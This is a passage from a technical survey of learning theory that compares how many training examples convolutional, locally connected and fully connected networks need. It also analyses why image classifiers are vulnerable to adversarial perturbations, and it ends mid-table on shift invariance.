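Li and colleagues show the disadvantage with a small example. Each input has d values, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that value. Because of the symmetry, the fully connected network's output can depend on a test input only through its inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the test inputs have their nonzero value in a position where every training example has a zero. All the inner products are then zero, so the network does no better than chance on those inputs, and its overall error rate is at least 25%. A convolutional network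 that applies a one-pixel filter and adds up the outputs has to learn only the sign of one weight.

The main task has inputs of 2d independent Gaussian values. The label indicates whether the sum of the squares of the first d values is greater than that of the last d. A fully connected network trained in any of these ways needs on the order of d² examples to get below a fixed error rate. The number of examples a suitable two-layer convolutional network needs does not grow with d.

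The d² arises because Gaussian inputs look the same after any rotation. A network that learns this function must therefore learn every rotated version of it from equally few examples. If a and b are the two halves of the input, the rotated versions include the sign of aᵀUb for every d×d orthogonal matrix U. Choosing one such matrix means fixing d(d − 1)/2 numbers, and each label supplies at most one bit of information. An input the size of a CIFAR-10 image has d = 1,536, which makes 1,178,880 numbers. (The theorem leaves a constant open, so this is not a count of the images needed.)

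In experiments, Li and colleagues labelled images by whether the first colour channel had a larger norm than the second. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones on both Gaussian noise and CIFAR-10 photographs.

This task is an odd model of vision, because the label depends on the squares of individual values and not on how neighbouring pixels relate. The proof also needs inputs that look the same after rotation, and photographs do not. It does not cover Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, because Adam keeps the symmetry only for shuffles of the input values.

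For training methods like Adam, Li and colleagues use a task that does involve neighbours. Two pixels are lit on a ring of d, and the network must determine whether they are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any method with the shuffling symmetry needs at least d/10 examples to bring its average error down to 25%, which is 308 examples for d = 3,072. A convolutional network that fits its training data needs nine examples for a 99% chance of making no errors. The gap here grows like d instead of d².

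### A pattern that gradient descent misses

Even with enough examples, training may fail to find the function. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, the input is a string of n bits, each 1 or −1, and the label depends on k consecutive bits at a fixed but unknown place. The hard case for a fully connected network is parity, where the label is the product of those k bits.

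The convolutional network in the proof starts with random filters of width k whose weights differ only in sign. Its constants are set so that a filter responds only if all k bits match its signs. With enough filters, every possible pattern has several that respond to it, so the output layer only has to learn which patterns at which positions go with which label. For k = 10, about 95,000 filters cover all 1,024 patterns with 99% probability. The number of filters needed grows like 2<sup>k</sup>, apart from smaller factors, so it stays polynomial in n if k is at most about log n.

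A fully connected network starts with weights that treat all positions alike. For n = 1,024 and k = 10, there are about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> sets of ten positions, and the starting network does not favour the 1,015 sets that are consecutive. The parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so on average the network's correlation with any one of them is tiny, and so is the gradient. With a million hidden units whose outputs are at most 1, the gradient for the output weights has an average squared length of at most about 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. Training is stuck at the start unless the network's size grows faster than any polynomial in n.

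This is a limit on computation, because it depends on the gradient being too small for a machine of finite precision to use. It does not show that fully connected networks need more examples.

### What locality and weight sharing are each worth

Weight sharing does not help on the consecutive-bits task, because the pattern always appears in the same place. This fits Poggio and colleagues' view that locality matters far more than weight sharing, but results on other tasks differ.

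Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, use an input of 4d Gaussian values, grouped in pairs. For each pair, the target function takes the square of the first value minus the square of the second. It adds up these differences within each half of the input, multiplies the two sums and divides by d. (A cap keeps the result bounded.) The number of examples needed grows as follows, with constants and smaller factors left out:

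| Network | Examples | With 4,096 input values |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | log² d | 100 |
| Locally connected | d | 1,024 |
| Fully connected | d² | 1,048,576 |

The locally connected network needs more examples than the convolutional one because it has a separate filter for each pair. Its random initialization treats the two values in a pair alike, so it has to learn which square to subtract from which separately for each of the 2d pairs, while a convolutional network learns this once. A fully connected network doesn't even have the pairs built in, and the rotations in the proof by Li and colleagues apply to it.

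The upper limits in this comparison hold for networks that minimize a penalized training error, but Wang and Wu do not prove that gradient descent finds such networks. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) prove their upper limits for a method similar to gradient descent. They also object that the earlier tasks do not resemble images, in which an object can appear anywhere against an irrelevant background.

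Their own task cuts the image into k patches of d values each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern with a plus or a minus sign, and Gaussian noise covers the whole image. The label is the sign. A CIFAR-10 image cut into patches of 4×4 colour pixels has k = 64 and d = 48, which gives these figures, again without constants and logarithms:

| Network | Examples | With 64 patches of 48 values |
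|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | at most k + d | 112 |
| Locally connected | at least kd, at most k(k + d) | 3,072 to 7,168 |
| Fully connected | at least k²d | 196,608 |

A locally connected network has to learn the pattern again in every patch. A fully connected one must also learn which values form a patch, which multiplies the number of examples needed by a further factor of about k. In this case, locality and weight sharing each reduce the number of examples needed at least 27-fold.

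These results do not contradict Poggio and colleagues, whose exponential gain concerns the number of units a network needs to represent a function. For the number of examples needed to learn one, weight sharing can matter about as much as locality. On Wang and Wu's task, each reduces that number by a factor of d, ignoring logarithmic factors, although with 4,096 input values the log² d term limits the reduction from sharing to about tenfold. Danhofer and colleagues, who credit the small filters of convolutional networks rather than their invariance to shifts, are therefore right about only some tasks. Weight sharing helps when the same pattern can appear in many places, as in photographs.

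Convolution can help even when the relevant pixels are far apart. Wang and Wu used 400 examples to train networks on functions that depended on only a few of 4,096 inputs. A six-layer convolutional network learned them whether those few inputs were close together or far apart. A two-layer fully connected network with ten hidden units fitted the training examples but failed on new ones. The convolutional network shrank its input fourfold at every layer, so its last layer could combine values from opposite ends of the input.

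### The Random Hierarchy Model

None of these tasks has more than a level or two of structure. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model to study deeper hierarchies. The model generates artificial data from the label downwards. Each class can be written as any of m different strings of s high-level features. Each of those features can in turn be written as any of m strings of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The bottom level, a string of s<sup>L</sup> symbols, is the input.

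Each task has a fixed set of randomly drawn rules. No string can stand for two features, so the input always determines the label. Strings that stand for the same feature are called synonyms.

The label is thus a tree of local functions, as in the approximation theorems, but the functions are not smooth. Changing a single input symbol can change the label. If networks can learn such data, smoothness is not necessary for learning a hierarchy, although the tree theorem relies on it.

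Take eight classes, eight possible symbols at each level, s = 2, L = 3 and m = 8. Every input has eight symbols, and the rules generate all 8<sup>8</sup> = 16,777,216 possible strings. With n<sub>c</sub> classes, Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

n<sub>c</sub> × m<sup>L</sup>

examples to bring their error below a tenth of that of guessing. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one string in 4,096. For a fixed m and s, this number grows only as a power of the input's length.

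The training set can be this small because synonyms occur with the labels in the same proportions. A network can therefore recognize synonyms by how often each short string appears with each class, replace them with a common symbol, and repeat this one level up. If each feature has v possible values, a training set of P examples contains about P/(n<sub>c</sub>mv) cases of a given string in a given place and class. The relative random error in the observed frequency is about one over the square root of that number. The true frequencies of strings that are not synonyms differ by a relative amount of about one over the square root of m<sup>L</sup>/(mv). These differences become visible once the random error is equally small, at P = n<sub>c</sub>m<sup>L</sup>.

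When Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that short strings carried no information about the class, deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing in most cases, even when trained on over 90% of all possible inputs. The data were still hierarchical, and the networks had the right structure for that hierarchy. A suitable hierarchy is therefore not enough for learning, because its lower levels must also carry some information about the class.

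Fully connected networks with one hidden layer needed training examples in proportion to the number of possible inputs, even to reduce their error to 70% of the error from guessing. Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with input length. However, their plotted experiment for these networks kept the input length at four symbols and varied only the size of the alphabet. With an alphabet of v symbols, the shallow network needed on the order of v<sup>4</sup> examples, compared with v³ from the formula for deep networks. The exponential growth with length is therefore a plausible extrapolation from this experiment.

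Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results to convolutional ones. So on these data, depth matters much more than convolution, and a fully connected network can learn the hierarchy from a similar number of examples.

Cagnetta and colleagues also applied the formula to CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, it gives 1,250 to 33,750 examples, which they consider comparable to the number modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs. With four levels instead of three, the range would be 6,250 to 506,250.

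### Later versions of the model

Weight sharing matters more in later work on the model. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) put s<sub>0</sub> blanks around each feature, so that it can move a little without changing the label. A locally connected network then needs about (s<sub>0</sub> + 1)<sup>L</sup> times as many training examples, where L is the number of levels in the hierarchy, but a convolutional network needs only about (s<sub>0</sub> + 1)² times as many. With three levels and four blanks, these factors are 125 and 25. With two levels, they are equal. Tomasini and Wyart tested only two and three levels, so it is a prediction that the gap keeps widening in deeper hierarchies.

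Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of a string from the others. According to their theory, learning the structure up to level ℓ takes a number of examples proportional to m<sup>ℓ+2</sup> for a convolutional network and m<sup>2ℓ+1</sup> for a transformer, which has neither small filters nor the same kind of weight sharing. For m = 4 and ℓ = 3, the transformer needs 16 times as many. The measured learning curves agreed with these rates. A locally connected network improved as fast as the convolutional one for the first two steps and then at the transformer's slower rate, which suggests that weight sharing accounts for the convolutional network's later advantage.

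These results rest on experiments and approximate calculations. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from about m<sup>L</sup> examples, apart from smaller factors, in polynomially many steps of gradient descent. Their method trains one layer at a time, starting at the input. Each layer learns to output an estimate of how likely each final label is given a single patch. Synonyms get nearly the same estimate, so the next layer can treat them as one symbol.

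The proof requires that strings with different meanings differ enough in how they predict the label, which Ren and colleagues show is likely for random rules in one range of sizes. It also assumes that the designer knows s and built the network to match the tree. It does not cover fully connected networks or training all layers together. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples is still a conjecture.

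### Functions that no network can learn

The Random Hierarchy Model is learnable because it leaks information about its lower levels. Not all compositionally sparse functions do this, and some have structure that no efficient learner can discover. As evidence, Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich and others, which assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

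Under this assumption, there is a polynomial p such that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function that a circuit with at most p(n) logic gates computes. All these functions are compositionally sparse. The result holds however the learner represents its answer, so small filters and weight sharing cannot overcome this limit.

The limit applies to the worst case. Danhofer and colleagues list classes of sparse functions that are easy to learn, such as polynomials in n yes-or-no variables with only a few terms. On the order of t²n examples are enough to learn one with t terms. They also note that any compositionally sparse function becomes learnable if the learner gets separate training examples for each constituent function. Image datasets normally supply only the final label, so something more specific than compositional sparsity must make photographs learnable.

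### Growing local filters

With ordinary training on photographs, a fully connected network does not seem to find local filters by itself. Deza and colleagues found that the weights of their fully connected networks stayed non-local. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) added a penalty called β-LASSO to the training. This is a variant of the ℓ1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights and so pushes many of them to zero.

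Neyshabur started from a shallow convolutional network and replaced its filters with full connections. Trained with β-LASSO, the fully connected network learned sparse filters that each covered a small region of the image, much like those of a locally connected network. It reached 85.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Both results were only slightly below those of its convolutional and locally connected counterparts.

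An earlier fully connected network, trained without data augmentation, had reached 58.1% on CIFAR-10. The newer network reached 82.45% even with β set to 0, so most of its improvement did not come from a large β. The strongest setting added less than three percentage points, though it may have mattered more for the filters than for accuracy.

The symmetry argument helps explain why this kind of penalty makes a difference. An ℓ2 penalty is the same after any rotation, but an ℓ1 penalty is not, because it favours weights that lie along the pixel axes. The d² bound of Li and colleagues therefore no longer applies. Shuffling the pixels does not change the ℓ1 penalty, so the penalty cannot favour pixels for being neighbours. The network has to learn from the training images which pixels belong together.

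However, data augmentation shifted and cropped those images, which requires information about how the pixels are arranged. The training data therefore supplies part of the structure that the designer removed from the network.

Local filters can still differ from one part of an image to another. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) trains a three-layer fully connected network on heavily augmented CIFAR-10 images, with a penalty that draws weights towards one another. After 400 epochs, the network had learned sparse local filters that were repeated at different places in the image, close to a true convolution. It was also more accurate on test images than the same kind of network trained with β-LASSO or without a penalty.

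### Scaling up

The other way to make up for missing structure is to use a larger network and more data. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, did this with multi-layer perceptrons, another name for fully connected networks. With large-scale pretraining, these reached 95% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on CIFAR-100. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. (Many later image models described as "all-MLP" apply the same weights to every patch of the image, so they are not fully connected in the sense used here.)

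The conclusion is largely right for CIFAR-10. A fully connected network with 95% accuracy closes most of the gap between Neyshabur's 85% and the 99.5% of the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison, although it still makes ten times as many errors as that model.

On ImageNet, scale replaced only part of what convolution provides. Bachmann and colleagues report 58% accuracy for their fully connected network, using newer labels, called ReaL, that accept several answers for some photographs. The 34-layer ResNet of He and colleagues had already reached about 75% in 2015 under the stricter original labels, without pretraining on other images.

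The theory suggests that the gap should be wider on larger images. In the task of Lahoti and colleagues, doubling the height and width of a 32×32 image with the same patch size raises k from 64 to 256. The convolutional network's bound rises from 112 to 304 examples, and the fully connected network's from about 200,000 to over three million.

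## Does suiting hierarchical functions make a network harder to fool?

Suiting hierarchical functions does not by itself make a network harder to fool. The approximation theorems guarantee that a deep network with suitable local connections can closely approximate a hierarchical function using few units. Resistance to attack also depends on how steep that function is and on whether training finds a network that is accurate at every input. The theorems assume a limit on the steepness and do not cover training.

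### From accuracy to robustness

There is a real link between approximation and robustness, because the theorems measure error by the largest difference over all possible inputs. Suppose that a network P differs from the target f by at most η at every input, and that f changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. For any change δ that an attacker makes,

|P(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ |P(x + δ) − f(x + δ)| + |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ η + L‖δ‖

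Let f be 1 for photographs of cats and −1 for photographs of dogs, and let the sign of the network's output decide the class. If the network's error η is 0.1 and f's steepness L is 10 in the ℓ∞ norm, no attack smaller than ε = 0.9/10 = 0.09 can succeed, which is almost three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. A perfectly accurate network would raise this threshold only to 0.1. With η still at 0.1, raising L to 100 would lower the threshold to 0.009, less than a third of the usual budget. Once a network is fairly accurate, its guaranteed robustness depends almost entirely on how steep f is.

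The inequality holds for every kind of network. With a limited number of units, a deep network may reach a smaller η than a shallow one on a hierarchical target, and to that extent the theory supports using a deep network. But a deep fully connected network that contains the tree can reach the same η.

Peng and Yang (2024) prove a statistical version in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*. A learner estimates f from noisy examples, and an attacker then shifts the inputs the learner must predict on. The smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve is of the same order as the smallest achievable maximum error without an attack plus half the most that any function in the class can vary within the attacker's range. The half arises because, even for a learner who knew f exactly, the best answer would be the midpoint between the highest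 and lowest values f might have at the original input.

Peng and Yang's theorem covers any class of functions, although their examples are smooth functions without a hierarchy. A hierarchy could reduce the error on unattacked inputs, but it cannot remove the theorem's term for the variation of the target function f, which depends only on f and the attacker.

For photographs, that variation should be close to zero, since a change of 8/255 rarely turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. If f is still 1 at the attacked image and the network outputs "dog", P must differ from f by more than 1 at that point. Every such adversarial example therefore proves that the trained network lacks the accuracy the theorems show to be possible.

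### Average error and maximum error

Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the training examples, and the average can be tiny even when the maximum is large. Suppose an "image" consists of 3,072 independent random values, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct output is always 0. A network outputs 1 if the average value exceeds 0.525, and 0 otherwise. The average of so many values is rarely that far from 0.5, so the network is wrong on fewer than one image in a million. But an attacker who raises every value by 8/255, capping each at 1, raises the average by about 0.031, which fools the network on about 87% of images. That percentage does not apply to photographs, which are far from random, but a low error rate on ordinary test images does not rule out a similar weakness.

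In *An analysis of training and generalization errors in shallow and deep networks*, Mhaskar and Poggio (2018) argue for measuring the maximum error, or the error at each point, instead of the average squared error. Their reasoning is based on the difference between the inputs that exact and approximate nodes receive, and does not involve adversarial attacks.

One of their examples shows how large the difference can be. They fit the function |cos x| on the circle from 128 exact samples, all taken between π/4 and π/2. One approximation matches the samples and has small errors throughout that interval, but is close to 0 elsewhere, including at x = 0, where the true value is 1. If the test points all came from the same interval as the samples, the average error would still be small.

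Mhaskar and Poggio also bound the error of a deep network at a single input, for a training method that penalizes steep constituent functions. Part of the bound is the distance to the nearest training input multiplied by

(1 + Nτ)<sup>H</sup>

where N measures the complexity of the most complex node, τ is the largest error in the training labels and H is the height of the hierarchy. With perfect labels this factor is 1. If Nτ = 1, it doubles with each level and reaches 1,024 at H = 10. This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that deep networks are fragile, but the guarantee gets weaker as the hierarchy gets taller.

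Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, notes that nobody had proved that training deep networks on squared error can achieve a small maximum error. Adversarial training seems a natural remedy because it penalizes the worst error in a neighbourhood of each example. If the examples cover the whole input space, those neighbourhoods do too.

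Imaizumi proves that ordinary adversarial training can fail when the output is a number instead of a class, because the training shifts the input but keeps the old label, and the correct value at the shifted input may be different. In some cases, the error has at least a 50% chance of staying above a fixed level no matter how many training examples there are. The correction is to estimate a new label for the shifted input, for instance by averaging the labels of nearby examples.

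With this correction, the maximum error shrinks at the best possible rate for smooth functions, apart from logarithmic factors. That rate depends on the total number of input variables. For a function with two derivatives, halving the maximum error takes 64 times as many examples with eight variables, and about 10<sup>463</sup> times as many with 3,072. A hierarchical target might allow a better rate, but Imaizumi's theorem does not use hierarchy.

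*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) considers targets that are themselves ReLU networks of a given design. It calculates how many examples any training algorithm would need to guarantee accuracy at every input, and finds that the number is impractically large. So even when an efficient network exists, there may be no practical way to learn it to the accuracy that robustness requires.

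### How much a hierarchy can amplify a change

Even a perfect copy of the target is as sensitive as the target itself, and a hierarchical function can be very sensitive. The papers on the tree theorem do not include the following calculation, but it needs only the shape of the tree. Suppose each node can amplify the largest change in its two inputs by a factor a. A tree with n inputs has log<sub>2</sub> n levels, so the whole tree can amplify a change by

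a<sup>log<sub>2</sub> n</sup>

For n = 1,024, which gives ten levels, this is 1 if a = 1, about 58 if a = 1.5, and 1,024 if a = 2.

Multiplication reaches the last of these figures. When both inputs of a multiplying node are 1, lowering each by a small amount lowers the product by about twice as much. A tree of such nodes computes the product of all 1,024 inputs, which Poggio and colleagues regard as the prototypical compositional function. Lowering every input from 1 to 0.999 lowers this product from 1 to 0.36. If the nodes took averages instead, the tree's output would drop only to 0.999.

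The polynomial that a deep network can compute with 39 units is sensitive for the same reason. If the sum inside it rises from 1 to 1.01, ten squarings raise the output from 1 to about 26,600. A network that approximates the polynomial accurately has to be just as steep.

The tree theorem excludes such cases because it limits the slopes of the constituent functions, which keeps *a* at or below 1. But the theorem for shallow networks puts the same limit on functions without a hierarchy, and that limit gives them the same protection.

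Low sensitivity is also not enough to make a network hard to fool. If a = 0.5, the ten-level tree shrinks every change at least 1,024-fold, including the differences between images of cats and dogs. With inputs between −1 and 1, no two scores could differ by more than about 0.002. The network would need an error below 0.001 to tell the classes apart.

### The law of robustness

Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) offer a possible explanation in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. Under their assumptions, with high probability, every network that fits the training labels closely enough has

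Lipschitz constant ≥ c × √(examples × input dimension / parameters)

apart from logarithmic factors, where c depends on how closely the network fits. "Closely enough" means that the labels contain random noise and the average squared training error is below the variance of that noise, so the network has partly memorized the noise. The weights must not be astronomically large.

The input distribution must also satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function of many variables is nearly constant on most inputs. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere satisfy it.

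The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels of 1 and −1. In d dimensions, isoperimetry implies that the function takes at least one of these two values with probability at most about e<sup>−d/L²</sup>. It therefore fits n examples with probability at most about e<sup>−nd/L²</sup>. A family of networks with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection of e<sup>p</sup> functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which gives the law when solved for L.

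The law gives the same minimum value for networks with equal numbers of parameters, however their units are connected. The ResNet-50 and the fully connected network that Kunhardt and colleagues attacked have about 23.5 and 23.1 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. Dividing the total number of training values by the number of parameters and taking the square root gives 2.56 for the ResNet-50 and 2.58 for the fully connected network, so their parameter counts cannot explain a gap in robustness between them.

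Depth might make a network harder to fool. In Bubeck and Sellke's version for networks with D layers, the minimum is smaller by a further factor of √D, which would make it 0.36 for 50 layers and 1.8 for two. They remark that, taken at face value, this favours depth over width. However, the dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' amplification factors is polynomially bounded. A lower minimum also allows a smoother network but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

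Bubeck and Sellke count a shared weight once, so at equal width their law is less favourable to convolutional networks than to fully connected ones. The convolutional layer with 1,728 weights and the fully connected layer with 201,326,592 have the same inputs and outputs. If these numbers were the networks' totals, the minimum would be about 340 times higher for the convolutional one. But a network that small might be unable to fit the noise in 50,000 labels, in which case the law would not apply to it. The law also does not contradict the tree theorem, because a small network can approximate a smooth hierarchical function without fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early can also keep a network from fitting the noise.

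The law's minimum cannot be raised much for networks in general. On a sphere, a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each training input and scaled by its label, fits all the labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant and needs only about as many parameters as the law requires. But this function only memorizes the training set and outputs values near zero far from it, so it is not useful on new images. The law relates smoothness to training error, while robust accuracy is measured on test images.

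Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with real data highly speculative. On MNIST, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. The law predicts one to ten million if the digits really vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions instead of 784. For ImageNet they predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion. That prediction assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would give 560 million parameters, a size that such networks had already reached. (They warn that these estimates may not be the right measure for the law.)

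The isoperimetry assumption also matters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a minimum of √(examples / parameters) for arbitrary distributions, which doesn't depend on the input dimension. On some data, about as many parameters as examples may therefore be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended the original law from squared error to many other losses, including common classification losses.

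### Hierarchical data under attack

No theorem about adversarial robustness for hierarchical data or compositionally sparse functions seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. Danhofer and colleagues argue for compositional sparsity in terms of approximation, optimization and generalization, and they do not list adversarial robustness among their open questions.

Recent work on the Random Hierarchy Model has addressed questions other than adversarial robustness. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) uses it to study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. This noise is random, not chosen by an attacker to do the most damage. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on locality and compositionality, proposes making the Random Hierarchy Model more realistic, explaining how training builds up hierarchical features,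 and looking for hidden hierarchies in real data.

The closest results concern properties other than hierarchical structure. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) derives the lowest achievable error under attack for smooth functions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses isoperimetry to show that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights, so small shared filters alone do not prevent them.

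*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports experiments in which sparse linear features, each of which depends on only a few input values, resisted attacks better than dense ones. This may be because an attack can change a sparse feature less. If a feature's weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change the feature by 55ε when the weights are spread evenly over 3,072 values, but by only 5.2ε when they are spread evenly over 27. A small convolutional filter has the same advantage at a single position, but the network then combines the outputs from many positions.

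A robustness theorem for the Random Hierarchy Model would first have to define a fair attack. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) uses a version with six symbols, in which each feature can be written as any of four pairs, so 24 of the 36 possible pairs have a meaning. Averaged over random rules, changing one symbol in a valid pair produces a synonym in 3 cases out of 35, a pair with a different meaning in 20 and a meaningless pair in 12. A synonym leaves the label unchanged, so a network that changes its answer is wrong. A change of meaning may also change the true label, so a new answer may be right. An input containing a meaningless pair has no correct answer, because the Random Hierarchy Model never generates such a pair.

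## Does convolution's indifference to shifts make it easier to fool?

Shift invariance can make a network easier to fool. A convolutional network gets this invariance by applying the same filters everywhere and averaging over all positions. Singla and colleagues argue that it is one cause of adversarial examples. They prove that it makes linear classifiers and some very wide networks easier to fool, and most of their experiments on real images support this. The case is weaker for large practical networks, which differ in many other ways, and work on related kinds of invariance has produced conflicting results.

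### Average brightness

Take a linear classifier with score w·x, where x lists the d pixel values of a grey image and the weights w have an ℓ2 length of 1. Suppose it has to give the same class to every circular shift of a training image. (In a circular shift, pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.)

Over all d shifts, each pixel value visits each position exactly once. The average of the shifted images is therefore a uniform grey, with every pixel equal to the image's average brightness x̄. The average score over all shifts is

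x̄ × (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>d</sub>)

If a threshold separates all shifts of one class from all shifts of the other, it also separates these averages. Every image in one class must then have a higher average brightness than every image in the other. If the two classes' ranges of average brightness overlap, no linear classifier can separate all their shifts.

The averages also limit the gap between the classes. The lowest score among the shifts of the brighter image is at most its average score, and the highest among the shifts of the darker image is at least its average. The gap is therefore at most the difference in average brightness times the sum of the weights. For a weight vector of length 1, that sum is largest, at √d, when all the weights are equal, so the best shift-invariant linear classifier adds up the pixels.

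Singla and colleagues consider a task with only two training images, a white dot and a black dot on grey. Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1. A linear classifier that isn't shift-invariant can put all its weight on the dot's pixel. The two images score 1 and −1, and an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of 1, which erases the dot. A shift-invariant linear classifier has to use the average brightness, which is 1/d for one image and −1/d for the other, where d is the number of pixels. Each image is therefore only 1/√d from the boundary.

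For a 32×32 image, that distance is 1/32, or about 0.031. The attacker darkens each of the 1,024 pixels by 1/1,024, about an eighth of a grey level in an ordinary image file. The white dot is still plainly visible, but the classifier now labels the image "black".

A classifier can be shift invariant without being this fragile. For example, one that adds an image's highest and lowest pixel values and labels the image "white" if the total is positive is exactly shift invariant. A convolutional network can make the same decisions if it takes the largest output over all positions instead of the average. To fool this classifier, an attacker has to dim the white dot to ½ and darken another pixel to −½, an ℓ2 change of about 0.71 at any image size. Invariance accounts for the drop from 1 to 0.71 here, and combining invariance with a linear boundary accounts for the rest of the drop to 0.031.

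### Why a wide network would draw a straight line

A neural network does not have to use a linear boundary, so Singla and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing very wide networks, to explain why training would produce one. In such a network, each weight barely changes during training. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network predicts by comparing a new image with each training image, multiplying each similarity by its own coefficient, and adding the results. The kernel is the formula for similarity, and it depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights.

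Let the training images be x and −x, like the two dots. By symmetry, their weights are equal and opposite, so the output for a new image z is proportional to k(z, x) − k(z, −x). For a fully connected network with one hidden layer,

k(z, x) = [2 z·x (π − φ) + ‖z‖ ‖x‖ sin φ] / π

where φ is the angle between z and x. Replacing x by −x reverses the sign of z·x and turns φ into π − φ, which has the same sine. When one similarity is subtracted from the other, the sine terms cancel and 2 z·x is left. The boundary is linear, and for the dots only the dot's own pixel matters.

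The convolutional network's kernel averages this similarity over all pairs of patches, one from each image. Every pixel appears in equally many patches, so the difference reduces to a constant times the product of the pixel sums of z and x. The network therefore classifies z by its average brightness, which gives the distance of 1/√d.

The proof makes strong assumptions. Both networks have one hidden layer, infinite width and no bias terms, and they fit the labels under squared error. The convolutional network also has circular padding and averages over all positions. The training set contains only two images, x and its exact negative, −x. If their average brightness is zero, the proof fails because the kernel does not distinguish x from −x.

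Networks of finite width still behaved much as predicted on the dots. Singla and colleagues used an attack that searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the network. It needed a change of nearly 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the convolutional one. But the fully connected network is robust only when the dot is at the pixel where it appeared in training. If the dot moves to another pixel, z·x is zero and the image lies on the predicted boundary.

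Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, ran a similar test with a vertical and a horizontal black stripe on grey, in 224×224-pixel images. Fooling the convolutional network took an ℓ2 change of 12.55, compared with 25.06 for a fully connected network of similar size. With a second attack, the changes needed were 17.36 and 25.39.

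This apparent confirmation cannot be due to average brightness. Stripes of equal size have equal average brightness, so no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate them, and the convolutional network must have learned something nonlinear. Its disadvantage is also at most a factor of two, whereas dots in an image of this size would give a factor of 224. Benz and colleagues themselves call the link to shift invariance vague.

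### Digits, clothes and house numbers

On real images, Singla and colleagues measured invariance with the consistency score from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), which is the percentage of images whose predicted class stays the same after a random shift. They plotted most of the robust accuracies without giving the numbers, so the results are best read as rankings.

Experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST compared fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers to convolutional networks with a single convolutional layer, circular padding and an average over all positions. These convolutional networks are exactly shift invariant. The fully connected ones had consistency scores of only 16 to 21, not far above the 10 expected from guessing among ten classes. Both types had similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected networks kept more of it under ten-step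 PGD in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, especially at large ε.

Their most informative experiment varies invariance within one design. Each network has 1,000 filters of 28×28 pixels, as large as a whole MNIST digit. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is simply a fully connected one with 1,000 hidden units. Circular padding lets the same filters slide to more positions, and the network averages the results:

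| Padding (pixels) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 18.1 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 21.7 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 71.5 | 97.8 |

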